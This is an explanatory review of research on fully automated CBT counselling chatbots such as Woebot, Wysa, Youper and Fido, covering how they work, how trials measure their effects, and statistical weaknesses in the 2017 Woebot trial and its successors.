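# Fully automated counselling chatbots: the evidence from Woebot, Wysa, Youper and Fido

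## What a fully automated counselling chatbot is and how its effect is measured

A fully automated counselling chatbot is a program that delivers psychological self-help in text conversation, with no clinician conducting or approving the sessions. Most of these programs draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. CBT lends itself to automation because much of it consists of set exercises, which therapists had long published in workbooks. The programs appeal because therapists are scarce and expensive, and some people would rather type into a phone than talk to a stranger. It is harder to tell whether the programs relieve depression and anxiety, and researchers have studied this in Woebot, Wysa, Youper and Fido, among others.

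### The four products

Woebot Labs, later called Woebot Health, was the San Francisco company, founded by Alison Darcy, that made Woebot. The chatbot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), and the company shut it down in the summer of 2025, as Aguilar reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025).

Touchkin, a company that operates in India, the United Kingdom and North America, developed Wysa. *Exploring the Role of App Features in Providing Continuity of Care* gives the app's launch year as 2016, while *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* gives it as 2017. Wysa is still available, and the company has since merged with April Health, which brings mental health care into primary care practices.

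Youper is also from San Francisco. Psychiatrist Jose Hamilton Vargas started the company with two co-founders in 2016, according to NeuronFeed's directory entry *Psychiatry meets AI*. The app is still on Apple's App Store.

Unlike the other three, Fido is a Polish-language university project. A team under the psychologist Jarosław Michałowski built it in Poznań with money from the Polish science ministry, as SWPS University's *Chatbot as an automated support tool for psychotherapy* describes. The university has since set up a company, Fido Therapeutics, to develop and deploy it, according to its *Nowe spin-offy Uniwersytetu SWPS* ("New spin-offs of SWPS University"). The published trial used a prerelease version, which participants reached through Messenger as registered testers.

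### One exercise, step by step

CBT starts from the observation that people's distress often depends less on an event than on what they believe about it. The ABC technique separates the two. Suppose a student texts a friend and hears nothing all day (A, the activating event). The student thinks "she's had enough of me" (B, the belief), then feels wretched and cancels the weekend's plans (C, the consequence). People tend to notice A and C but miss B, so writing down all three is itself part of the therapy.

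The therapist then questions the belief by asking the student about it, a method called Socratic questioning. What is the evidence that the friend has had enough? Has she gone quiet before, and if so, why? If this works, the student reaches a thought that fits the facts better, such as "she's probably at work". *Acceptability and Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Therapy for Anxiety and Depression (Youper)* (Mehta, Niles and colleagues, 2021) breaks Youper's version into four steps: identify the thoughts, identify the distortions in them, examine the evidence, and find alternative thoughts.

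A scripted chatbot, whose replies its developers write in advance, can run this exercise without understanding friendship or text messages. *Waiting for a digital therapist* (Grodniewicz and Hohol, 2023) reproduces a sample conversation with Woebot. The user types that they are feeling bad. Woebot asks whether the problem is low mood, and the user taps a button to confirm. It then offers a choice between challenging a thought and doing something practical right now. The user picks the first, and Woebot explains in several short messages how thoughts affect feelings. After some of these messages, the user has only one button to press.

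Later the user types the thought, "Nobody loves me". The program asks whether this assumes that one bad event means things will stay bad. When the user picks "yes", the program names the distortion, overgeneralization, and defines it. At the end of the exercise, it invites the user to rewrite the thought.

The user makes nearly all the judgements in that exchange. The program asks a question and accepts the answer, much as a worksheet would. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (2017) reports a trial in which Woebot's introductory messages likewise compared the bot to a "choose your own adventure self-help book".

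### Decision trees and intent classification

A decision tree is a branching script. At each point the program shows a prewritten message, and the user's reply determines which message comes next. If every reply is a button, the program needs no language processing. Woebot in 2017 mostly worked this way, but it used language processing at certain points to route typed answers. The tree had the same structure for every participant.

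Similarly, each Youper conversation followed a fixed sequence. The user named an emotion, rated its intensity from 0 to 100%, selected contributing factors from a list, typed a few words about the cause, did an exercise and rated the emotion again. In the paper's sample conversation, the program picked the exercise at random from a menu that included mindfulness, problem solving and gratitude journaling.

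Intent classification matches the many different sentences users type to the limited number of branches in a dialogue tree. Developers collect example sentences, label each with a category and train a model to assign new sentences to the same categories. The category then determines the reply. Psychotherapists prepared Fido's training data. According to SWPS University, the program sorts what users write into kinds of thought, emotion and situation, and it has a category for suicidal thoughts, which triggers a message with helpline numbers. In other parts of the conversation, Fido's users choose from fixed options.

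Wysa relies more on free text but divides the work in the same way. The University of Plymouth's trial registration, *Clinical Investigation of Wysa*, specifies that the app uses language processing to understand what people write "but not to generate responses". Such a system typically fails by giving a sensible reply to something the user did not mean. This happens often enough that Wysa's developers trained a separate classifier to detect objections such as "That's not what I said". Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian (2018) tested the classifier in *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being*.

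A generative chatbot, by contrast, uses a large language model to compose each reply during the conversation. Woebot Health tested one in a trial that Campellone, Flom and colleagues report in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. Fido's successor, Fido 2.0, combines language models with knowledge graphs, according to EuroBiotech's *Szymon Skulimowski*. A generative chatbot can respond to things its developers never anticipated, but clinicians can't read all its possible replies in advance, as they can with a scripted chatbot. Results for one kind are therefore weak evidence about the other.

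A chatbot can be labelled "AI" even if it chooses its replies mainly by decision tree, as the program studied by Mehta and colleagues did. They define "AI therapy" by its chat interface, its help at the moment of need and its personalisation.

### How much human help participants had

Studies of "fully automated" chatbots can still involve substantial human contact, which may itself have an effect. *Engagement, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of the Self-Care and Coach-Supported Versions*, a pilot trial of another app, Vira, compared users who also had a human coach with users who had only the app. After 12 weeks, the coached group's depression scores had improved by nearly half a standard deviation more than those of the app-only group.

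Participants in the 2017 Woebot study learned on the first day that a psychologist was "keeping an eye on things", though not in real time, and that they should not use the service as a replacement for therapy. Some may have kept up their daily check-ins partly because they thought somebody would look at them. The study still fits the definition of full automation because no psychologist conducted the conversations.

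Participants in the Fido trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot on Anxiety* (Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues, 2024), had more contact with the researchers. The researchers emailed them five times in two weeks to ask how long they had spent on the chatbot or the book, and acknowledge that these emails could serve as reminders. They also offered technical help, and most participants came to the laboratory to fill in questionnaires. The researchers could in principle have read the conversations too, because Messenger treats a chat with a bot as messages to a Facebook page, and the consent form warned participants of this.

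Participants in the Youper study were paying subscribers whom no researcher coached or reminded, but many had professional help elsewhere. Of the 4,517 participants, 2,994 reported a diagnosis, and Mehta and colleagues asked only these users about treatment. Among them, 2,161 (72%) were taking prescribed medication or having psychotherapy.

Wysa needs the most care because the company sells human help alongside the chatbot. Wysa's *FAQs* describe it as "both" a human and a robot. The chatbot is free, and paying users can have 30- to 45-minute live text sessions with psychologists who hold master's or doctoral degrees. An App Store listing, Wysa's *Selfcare for mood and wellness*, priced the self-help tools at $99.99 a year and the tools plus a coach at $99.99 a month.

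Two of the studies tested Wysa without human support. Inkster and colleagues examined only the free chatbot in an early version of the app, and *Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases* used a modified app without access to a human therapist. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) gave Wysa to one of two groups of patients in England's National Health Service (NHS), while both groups continued with standard care. Patients in each group averaged nearly six NHS therapy sessions during the study, so the trial can show whether Wysa adds anything to therapy but not how people fare with Wysa alone.

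### Self-help, or a substitute for a counsellor?

The companies have mostly avoided calling their products therapists. Woebot's website described it as "your personal mental health ally". Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, point out that the site told visitors Woebot should not replace clinical care, but also presented it as an answer to waiting lists and distance from a clinic. They worry that users will overestimate what such a program can do. DiMe's company profile, *Woebot Case Study*, claimed that Woebot creates a bond comparable to the one between patients and human therapists.

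Youper went furthest in describing its app as therapy. Besides the term "AI therapy" in the 2021 paper, Youper used "CBT Therapy Chatbot" in an earlier App Store listing, where it also quoted Apple's description of the app as "a pocket counselor". In its current listing, Youper calls the app an "Emotional Health Assistant" and states that it is no substitute for professional care. Wysa's researchers likewise write that its features do not replace face-to-face psychotherapy. Michałowski wants users to understand that Fido is not a psychotherapist, and plans for Fido 2 put a therapist between the patient and the program.

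Grodniewicz and Hohol argue that good evidence for CBT is not automatically good evidence for a chatbot that uses its principles, because the evidence may come from trained therapists who saw clients one to one over many sessions. They call the mistaken inference the "efficacy overflow argument" and find it implicit in much of the marketing. Trials also support self-guided CBT over the internet, as Mehta and colleagues note, so it is reasonable to expect some benefit from a CBT chatbot, but each product still needs its own trials. To show that a chatbot could replace a counsellor, a trial would have to compare the two. The 2017 Woebot trial compared the chatbot with an ebook, and the Fido trial used a self-help book.

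### What the questionnaires measure

Nearly every result in these studies is based on self-report questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled a person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27, with higher totals indicating worse symptoms. A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 or more as moderately severe, and above 20 as severe. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven items and a range of 0 to 21. Scores above 10 indicate moderate anxiety and scores above 15 severe anxiety. A score on either questionnaire is not a diagnosis.

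Youper's version of the PHQ-9 left out the suicide question and split another item in two, so its totals are not strictly comparable with those from the standard form. Karkosz and colleagues used the PHQ-9 alongside other scales of depression, worry and anxiety.

Self-reported results can be biased because people know whether they are using a chatbot, and those who expect it to help may answer a little more positively. Karkosz and colleagues tried to limit this bias by not telling participants their hypothesis that the chatbot would do better than the book.

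Meinert and colleagues took a difference of at least 2 points on the PHQ-9 as clinically meaningful. This is not a demanding standard, since a person who goes from sleeping badly nearly every day to sleeping badly on several days improves by 2 points. Statistical significance is different and concerns only whether chance could easily have produced a difference, so a very large study can find a significant difference that no patient would notice. A small study can also miss a difference that matters. Meinert and colleagues calculated that they needed 393 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, while the 2017 Woebot trial had 70 participants and the Fido trial 81.

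### Separating the chatbot's effect from everything else

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 200 people with an average PHQ-9 score of 14, half to a chatbot and half to a comparison group. A month later, both groups average 11. The between-group difference is zero, so the best estimate of the chatbot's own effect is also zero. Without a comparison group, the chatbot would have looked like a success, because the within-group change of 3 points is more than the 2 points that count as meaningful.

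People in a comparison group can improve for several reasons. Exams end, other treatment starts to work, and low moods often lift without treatment. Another reason is a statistical effect called regression to the mean. Symptoms go up and down, and people tend to download an app or join a study when theirs are unusually bad. When they are measured again later, their symptoms will, on average, be closer to their usual level, whatever they did in between.

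The 2018 Wysa study shows how much depression scores can fall with hardly any use of the chatbot. Inkster and colleagues selected users who had given the worst possible answers to the first two PHQ-9 questions, so they expected regression to the mean. Among these users, 21 opened the app only on the two days when they filled in the questionnaire. Their average score still fell from 19.9 to 16.3.

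Random assignment deals with this problem, because regression to the mean should affect both groups alike. How to interpret the result then depends on what the control group received. A waiting-list group receives nothing from the study until it ends, so a chatbot that outperforms it is better than waiting, though part of the advantage may come from the sense of receiving help. An active control group receives something that is also meant to help, which makes for a harder test. Fido's control group had chapters of *Mind Over Mood*, a CBT workbook with exercises much like the chatbot's own. Woebot's control group had an ebook with information about depression and where to find treatment. This falls somewhere between a waiting list and an active control, so the same chatbot could outperform the ebook but only match the workbook.

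To compare results across different questionnaires, researchers often convert them to Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the standard deviation in the invented trial is 6 points, the chatbot group's change over time gives a d of 3/6 = 0.5, and the difference between the groups gives a d of 0. Both calculations are legitimate, but abstracts are not always clear about which one is reported. Youper's figure of 0.57 for anxiety is a change over time in a single group. The Vira trial's figure of 0.45 for depression is a difference between groups, which makes it much better evidence of an effect even though it is smaller.

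The effect size of 0.63 in the 2018 Wysa study is a probability, not a Cohen's d. It is the probability that a randomly chosen frequent user improved more than a randomly chosen infrequent one, so 0.5 would mean no difference. Inkster and colleagues put the equivalent d at about 0.47.

Attrition, the loss of participants who stop supplying data, can bias even a randomised trial, especially when the rate differs between groups. In the 2017 Woebot trial, 31% of the ebook group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. If the ebook readers who left were mostly those who felt better and lost interest, the remaining readers would look worse than the full group was, and Woebot would look better by comparison. The bias would run the other way if most of those who left felt worse.

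The usual safeguard is intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the product or finished the study. This preserves the benefit of randomisation, but missing scores have to be estimated. The Woebot researchers estimated theirs statistically from the data they had. They assumed that, given those data, whether a score was missing did not depend on what it would have been, which no one can verify from the data. Meinert and colleagues lost 30 of their 76 patients, and their statistician advised against estimating missing scores in so small a sample, so they analysed the 46 who remained.

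## The 2017 Woebot trial with university students

Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick, Molly Vierhile and Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, tested an early version of the chatbot at the start of 2017 and reported the trial that June in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*. As far as they knew, it was the first randomised trial of a text-only therapy chatbot. The trial followed 70 students for about two weeks, and reviewers and journalists have since cited it as evidence that chatbots can deliver CBT.

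### Recruitment and design

The researchers posted a flyer on social media sites aimed at a US university community to recruit students who felt they had symptoms of depression and anxiety. They received 204 registrations in three weeks and 115 replies to a follow-up email asking for confirmation. They discarded 45 of those replies, about two in five, as apparently machine-generated, because the email addresses followed nearly the same pattern and the answers were identical. The $10 paid for each completed set of questionnaires may have attracted the fakes. The check was sensible, but it would have missed fakes with more varied addresses and answers.

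A computer assigned 34 of the remaining 70 people to Woebot and 36 to *Depression in College Students*, a free ebook from the National Institute of Mental Health, a US government agency. Participants knew which they had been given. They filled in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a 20-item scale of positive and negative feelings at the start and two to three weeks later. There was no later follow-up, so the trial can't show whether any benefit lasted.

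Fitzpatrick and her co-authors did not enter the trial in a public registry because they considered a study of nonclinical students exempt. Registration commits researchers to a main outcome and a way of analysing it before they see any data. This trial had four outcomes and found a difference only on depression. Depression was probably always meant to be the main outcome, since the researchers based their sample size on it, but no public record confirms this.

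The sample size calculation is optimistic. The authors state that 70 people gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4. By the standard formula, a plain comparison of two groups needs nearly 200 people for that. The authors adjusted for starting scores, which lowers the number, but it only falls to 70 if people's first and second PHQ-9 scores correlate at about 0.8, which is high for depression scores taken two weeks apart.

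### Results

The final scores below are adjusted for starting scores and include estimates for people who dropped out, so subtracting one column from another gives only a rough idea of the change.

| Questionnaire | Woebot, start | Woebot, end | Ebook, start | Ebook, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 14.30 | 11.14 | 13.25 | 13.67 |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 18.05 | 17.35 | 19.02 | 16.84 |
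| Positive feelings | 25.54 | 26.88 | 26.19 | 26.02 |
| Negative feelings | 24.87 | 25.98 | 28.74 | 27.53 |

The Woebot group finished 2.5 points better than the ebook group on depression (d = 0.44, P = 0.017). This difference is larger than the 2 points that Meinert and colleagues later treated as clinically meaningful, but the estimate is imprecise. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about half a point, which hardly anyone would notice, to about 4.6 points, which would matter a good deal.

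The ebook group's depression scores did not improve, which is a little surprising given regression to the mean. Some of Woebot's advantage may come from this group doing worse than comparison groups normally do, which can easily happen by chance with 36 people.

The groups did not differ significantly on anxiety or on positive or negative feelings. The ebook group's final average for anxiety was slightly lower than the Woebot group's. Among people who completed the second questionnaire, anxiety fell over the two weeks regardless of group (d = 0.37). Fitzpatrick and colleagues take this as a sign that the ebook was a relatively strong comparison, since reading about depression can relieve distress. But regression to the mean could also explain the fall, and the trial had no untreated group to distinguish the two explanations.

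Attrition was also uneven (31% with the ebook, 9% with Woebot). Those who left and those who stayed did not differ significantly at baseline, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't tell us how the leavers felt two weeks later. If the 11 missing ebook readers finished 3 points lower than the statistical estimates assumed, the ebook group's average would fall by about 0.9 points. Woebot's lead would then shrink from 2.5 points to 1.6, probably too little to reach statistical significance in a trial of this size. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the example shows how much the result depends on people who supplied no final data.

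Engagement was the trial's most impressive finding. Woebot users checked in 12 times on average, nearly always on different days, and the least active user checked in 8 times. Conversations lasted between 90 seconds and 10 minutes, so an average user spent between 20 minutes and two hours with the program in total. The company collected these figures without linking them to individual participants, so the researchers could not test whether people who used Woebot more improved more.

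Participants who used Woebot rated their overall satisfaction at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 among those given the ebook. The most common complaint about Woebot, from 10 people, was that it misinterpreted what they said or couldn't handle unexpected answers, and 4 reported conversations that looped.

### What the ebook comparison leaves open

The ebook does not teach CBT, and nobody checked in on the people given it. The researchers could not tell who had opened it, though 13 people left comments suggesting they had read it at least once.

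Woebot users received CBT lessons through conversation. They also got a message every day or two inviting them to talk, a record of their moods, a weekly chart, questions about a personal goal, and sympathetic replies. Any of these might have lowered their PHQ-9 scores. Knowing that they had been given a new chatbot, while the other group got a government booklet, might also have lowered them.

Separating these explanations would take different comparison groups. Researchers could test whether conversation helps by giving one group the same CBT lessons as ordinary web pages, with the same reminders. They could test whether the CBT helps by comparing Woebot with a chatbot that is equally friendly and persistent but teaches no CBT. They could test the effect of the reminders by sending daily messages to the ebook readers too. The 2017 trial compared the whole package only with an ebook, so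 it can support the claim that Woebot reduced depression more than the ebook did over two weeks, but it provides little evidence about why.

When asked what was best about Woebot, 12 participants mentioned something they had learned, 9 the accountability of daily check-ins, and 7 its empathy or personality. Only 2 of the 12 who mentioned learning referred to insights about their thoughts, the part most specific to CBT. These comments don't show whether the CBT content or the conversational delivery was responsible for Woebot's effects. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two, and recommend comparing Woebot with an interactive online CBT programme in future work.

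Laura Eltahawy and colleagues at Pace University and the William Alanson White Institute later ran a trial that comes closer to separating the effects of these ingredients. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reported on their 2023 paper, *Can robots do therapy?* The researchers recruited students in much the same way, used the same questionnaires and also measured the outcome after two weeks. One group had Woebot and another had reading material about depression. A third talked to ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly rephrases what the user types, offering conversation without CBT. The fourth used Daylio, a mood diary for daily self-monitoring without conversation.

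All four groups improved on average, and the main analysis found no differences between them. When the researchers looked at each group's change separately, the ELIZA group had improved significantly on all four outcomes, but the Woebot group had improved significantly only on anxiety. In the 2017 trial, by contrast, Woebot's advantage was on depression.

The later trial was too small to show that Woebot is no better than ELIZA. Of 120 people recruited, only 65 finished, leaving between 14 and 18 in each group. A comparison of 18 people with 14 has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, more than twice the effect reported in 2017. The later trial therefore failed to reproduce the earlier result but did not really contradict it. With groups this small, separate before-and-after tests can also easily favour a different group each time a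 trial is run.

### Numbers that do not fit together

Several figures in the 2017 paper are odd or inconsistent. Most are probably slips, and some matter much more than others.

The two groups started the trial with average GAD-7 anxiety scores of 18 and 19 out of 21, and 52 of the 70 participants scored in the severe range. If the published averages cover all 70, those 52 must have averaged at least 19.8, which means reporting nearly every symptom nearly every day. This is possible, since the researchers were looking for anxious students, and "nonclinical" may only mean that they recruited outside a clinic. In that case, though, the sample was severely anxious, and "nonclinical" looks like a poor reason for not registering the trial. Nearly half the participants also had moderately severe or severe depression scores.

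Another possibility is a scoring error. If answers were scored from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, everyone's total would be 7 points too high, and the true averages would be about 11 and 12, which would fit better with the depression scores. This is a guess that nothing in the paper confirms. Such an error would make the description of the sample wrong but would not affect the comparison between groups, because both groups' scores would be too high by the same amount.

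In the Woebot group, the PHQ-9 answer that changed most (d = 2.09) was to the question about moving or speaking slowly, or being fidgety and restless. The next largest change was 0.65, for appetite. Energy changed by only 0.06 and feeling down by 0.14, though one would expect a CBT program to do more for low mood than for fidgeting.

An effect of 2.09 is very large for a question that people answer from 0 to 3. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.7, the average fell by about 1.5 points, nearly half of the group's improvement on the PHQ-9. This could be a fluke or a coding mistake at one of the two time points. Such a mistake would probably affect both groups equally and cancel out when comparing them, but the paper reports these changes only for the Woebot group, so readers cannot check. The result at least makes it harder to describe the improvement as a lift in mood.

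The paper reports its main test, on depression, as F = 6.47 (P = 0.01) in the abstract but F = 6.03 (P = 0.017) in the body. The P value is calculated from F, and a larger F means stronger evidence. Both results favour Woebot and have P values below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy appears to matter little.

The discrepancy between the F values in the abstract and the results matters more when the number of outcomes is considered. Testing several outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies each P value by the number of tests. The authors report that the depression result remains significant after correction, with a P of 0.04, but they do not give the number of tests. The results cover four outcomes, and multiplying the uncorrected P of 0.017 by four gives 0.068, which is above the 0.05 threshold. Three tests would give 0.051. The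 abstract's larger F would give 0.04 with three tests, so the corrected figure may come from that version of the analysis. This does not show that the effect is false, and there is little practical difference between 0.04 and 0.07, but "robust" is too strong a word for the result.

The authors describe an intention-to-treat analysis of all 70 participants, but they report it with 48 error degrees of freedom. Error degrees of freedom are roughly the number of people analysed minus the number of quantities the model estimates. With 70 people, two groups and one starting score, there should be 67, and 48 would normally mean that 51 people were analysed.

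A figure of 48 degrees of freedom is compatible with the method the authors say they used, multiple imputation, which fills in the missing scores several times, analyses each completed version and combines the results. Combining them can lower the degrees of freedom because estimated scores carry less information than real ones. But the figure could also mean that the calculation left out people with missing data, which would make the uneven attrition a more serious problem.

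Later reviewers have read the trial paper differently. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, list the trial among those that analysed only people who finished. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, count 31 Woebot users and 25 ebook readers. Their total of 56 matches the published dropout percentages, but the trial paper reports final data for 58 people, perhaps because some gave only partial answers.

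The paper also has some smaller errors, which don't change any conclusion. It describes the sample as 67% female, which is 47 women out of 70, but the table of participants records gender for only 58 people, and 47 out of 58 is 81%. For negative feelings, the published P value is 0.912, but the F beside it implies about 0.34. The effect size in the next column is given as 0.344, so a value was probably put in the wrong place. These errors suggest that nobody checked the tables very carefully, so it would be better to see the raw data before relying on the second decimal place of any other figure.

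### The authors' cautions and the trial's reputation

Fitzpatrick and colleagues called their trial a feasibility study and its evidence of efficacy preliminary. They pointed out the small sample, the short treatment and the lack of follow-up, and noted that students at one university might not represent other people. They asked for a replication with more participants, a longer course of treatment and later measurements. Others have mostly repeated the bolder conclusion in the abstract, that chatbots "appear to be a feasible, engaging, and effective way to deliver CBT".

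An article carried by the World Economic Forum (2017) in the week of publication fairly called the result "promising". Woebot's website later quoted the abstract's conclusion, according to VICE's *I Tried to Treat My Depression With AI Therapy*. The comparison was an ebook containing no CBT, though the VICE article describes it as "information-only CBT apps". The journalist also wondered whether the result was correlation or causation, which random assignment is meant to settle. A better question is which part of the package caused the improvement.

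Academic writers have repeated the trial's conclusion without its hedges. A table in the review *Next-Generation Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression* summarises the trial as showing that an automated agent "can effectively deliver CBT". The Mental Elf blog post *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* cites the trial for a claim worded almost as it is in the abstract, and presents it as something research had already suggested before generative chatbots appeared.

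In *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, Im and Woo (2025) cite the trial as reporting that users may form a working alliance with Woebot, although their own table correctly marks alliance as "not reported" for this study. Some participants called the bot "he" or a friend, but the researchers did not use an alliance questionnaire and recommended that future studies do so.

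The meta-analyses, which combine results across trials, are more critical. Gong and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. Most research on talking treatments has the same problem, so it is a reason for caution about the whole field more than about this trial in particular. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average effect on depression of 0.36 across 13 trials, so Woebot's 0.44 is not an outlier. However, 8 of the 15 trials in the review met fewer than three of six quality criteria, and averaging trials does not remove the weaknesses they share.

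Pooling the trials also hides the problem with the ebook. Hang and colleagues put the 2017 ebook and the CBT workbook from the Fido trial in one category, "information only", and Yuan and colleagues class both as books. But the workbook teaches the same skills as the chatbot, and Fido showed no advantage over it. The grouping matters because the average benefit for depression that Yuan and colleagues found was no longer statistically significant when they left out the trials that compared a chatbot with a book.

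## Woebot's later trials and its closure in 2025

After 2017, researchers tested Woebot in longer trials, mostly using versions rewritten for new mothers, adolescents, or people with drink or drug problems. Woebot Health staff co-wrote the papers on nearly all of these trials. Most of the trials did not reproduce the chatbot's earlier advantage in reducing depression, and the best-supported benefit was a fall in substance use.

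### New mothers

Doctors at Stanford recruited 192 women in hospital just after they had given birth. They assigned 96 to Woebot and 96 to usual care, and sent both groups the same questionnaires six weeks later. 152 women completed both surveys. Gunaseelan, Ramachandran and Suharwardy (2021) first presented the scores on a conference poster, *Efficacy of an Automated Conversational Agent on Postpartum Mental Health*. Suharwardy, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) then published the trial in *Feasibility and impact of a mental health chatbot on postpartum mental health*. Their co-authors included Alison Darcy and Athena Robinson of Woebot Health.

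The chatbot group's average PHQ-9 score fell from 4.41 to 3.09, reported as a significant improvement (P = 0.025), while the usual-care group's fell from 3.36 to 3.23. Both groups started with averages below 5, the threshold for mild depression, so there was very little depression to treat. They finished only 0.14 points apart. The Woebot group's larger fall came almost entirely from starting about a point higher, a pattern that regression to the mean would produce. Scores on the anxiety and postnatal depression scales did not change significantly.

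The poster gives a P value of 0.025 for the change within the chatbot group, but with the published standard deviation and the poster's 68 chatbot users, that test should give about 0.002. A comparison of the two groups' changes would give a value closer to 0.025, so the reported figure may come from a mislabelled between-group test. However, *Understanding the impact of an AI-enabled conversational agent mobile app*, a later study of chatbot users around pregnancy and birth, summarises the trial as finding no significant difference between the groups. Either way, the starting scores make the trial weak evidence about treating depression.

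*Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of a Woebot version called W-PPMA. The researchers recruited women less than three months after birth through PowerMom, a research app for pregnancy and motherhood. Participants spent eight weeks either with W-PPMA or on a waiting list. Gift cards worth up to $175 attracted 580 fraudulent accounts, about twice the number of real participants. The researchers removed these accounts before randomisation.

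The researchers planned to enrol 450 women, but the sponsor stopped enrolment after 296 had consented. The registry entry, Woebot Health's *W-PPMA for Postpartum Mothers*, lists the trial as terminated, with 281 participants. Ajayi and colleagues say that the trial had already met its target for including under-represented groups, that the sponsor wanted results sooner, and that the full enrolment target was difficult to reach in time. A further 14 women withdrew, 12 of them from the W-PPMA group, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis despite calling it intention-to-treat. That left 144 women with the app and 123 on the waiting list.

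The depression analysis covered only the 97 women who started with at least mild symptoms on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicide. The W-PPMA group improved by 0.7 points on average, while the waiting-list group did not improve (d = 0.16, not significant). Nine women in each group improved by 4 points or more. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimated benefit of W-PPMA was 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points better to 0.7 points worse, so a worthwhile benefit is possible but was not shown.

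Ajayi and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to the trial stopping early. That is reasonable, but full enrolment would not have fixed the problem, because only 36% of the women had enough symptoms to be included in the depression analysis. At that rate, full enrolment of 450 would have supplied about 160 women for the analysis. That would have given a good chance of detecting an effect of around 0.44, but not the smaller effect of 0.30 that the researchers had planned for.

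The result looks better among women who followed the protocol. Their scores improved by 1.4 points with W-PPMA and worsened by 0.7 points on the waiting list (d = 0.57), but this difference was also not significant after correction for multiple tests. Women in the W-PPMA group had to open the app at least weekly for half the programme to qualify, and only 76 of the 144 met all the requirements. Women who keep using an app may differ from those who give up, perhaps because they are less depressed or have more time, so this comparison loses much of randomisation's protection against bias.

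Perceived stress was the only significant result. It fell by 1.59 points more with W-PPMA, on a scale from 0 to 40, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 2.4. That interval looks oddly narrow. The paper's intervals for stress, postnatal depression, anxiety and bonding with the baby are all about 1.7 points wide, but the women's stress scores were spread roughly twice as widely as their anxiety scores. The stress interval should probably be wider too, unless stress was unusually steady over time. At twice the width, it would just include zero. Stress was also one of several exploratory outcomes, so the result needs replication before it can be relied on.

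The women used W-PPMA on a median of 9 days out of 56 and completed a median of 1.5 exercises, although the researchers had asked for five minutes a day. In 2017, students had checked in 12 times in about two weeks. Low use is understandable when caring for a newborn, but a programme for new mothers has to work in those circumstances. The paper calls the engagement "notable" and concludes that its findings "suggest benefits for depressive symptoms", although the depression results do little to support that conclusion.

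### Problem drinking and drug use

W-SUDs, the version of Woebot for substance use, added material on cravings and relapse to the usual CBT lessons. Stanford researchers and company staff first tested it without a control group, as Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues (2021) report in *A Therapeutic Relational Agent for Reducing Problematic Substance Use (Woebot)*. They then ran a randomised trial, which Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues (2021) describe in *A randomized controlled trial of a therapeutic relational agent*. In the summer of 2020 they recruited 180 US adults who screened positive for substance misuse, mostly of alcohol. They gave 88 of them W-SUDs for eight weeks and put the other 92 on a waiting list.

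The main outcome was the number of "substance use occasions" in the past month. Each substance counts once for each day it is used, so someone who drinks and smokes cannabis on the same day adds two. Participants averaged about 30 occasions at the start. The average fell by 9.1 in the W-SUDs group and by 3.3 in the waiting-list group, a difference of 5.8 occasions a month (P = 0.039).

The company announced the result under the headline *New RCT Shows Woebot Reduced Problematic Substance Use Occasions By One Third*. Occasions fell by a third in the W-SUDs group, from a starting average of 27.9, but they also fell by about a tenth in the waiting-list group, which did not have the app. The difference between the groups was about a fifth of the average participant's starting use, which is still a useful effect if it is real.

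There are some reasons to doubt this result. Participants reported their own substance use and knew which group they were in, and people expecting a program in eight weeks may put off cutting down until then. The waiting-list group also started with worse drug problems, with 41% scoring as moderate or severe on a drug-abuse questionnaire, compared with 22% of the W-SUDs group. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment rarely removes such a difference completely. Craving, confidence in resisting urges and substance-related problems did not differ significantly between the groups. Attrition was fairly low, at 17 people from the W-SUDs group and 11 from the waiting list, and 16 of the 17 had never registered with the app.

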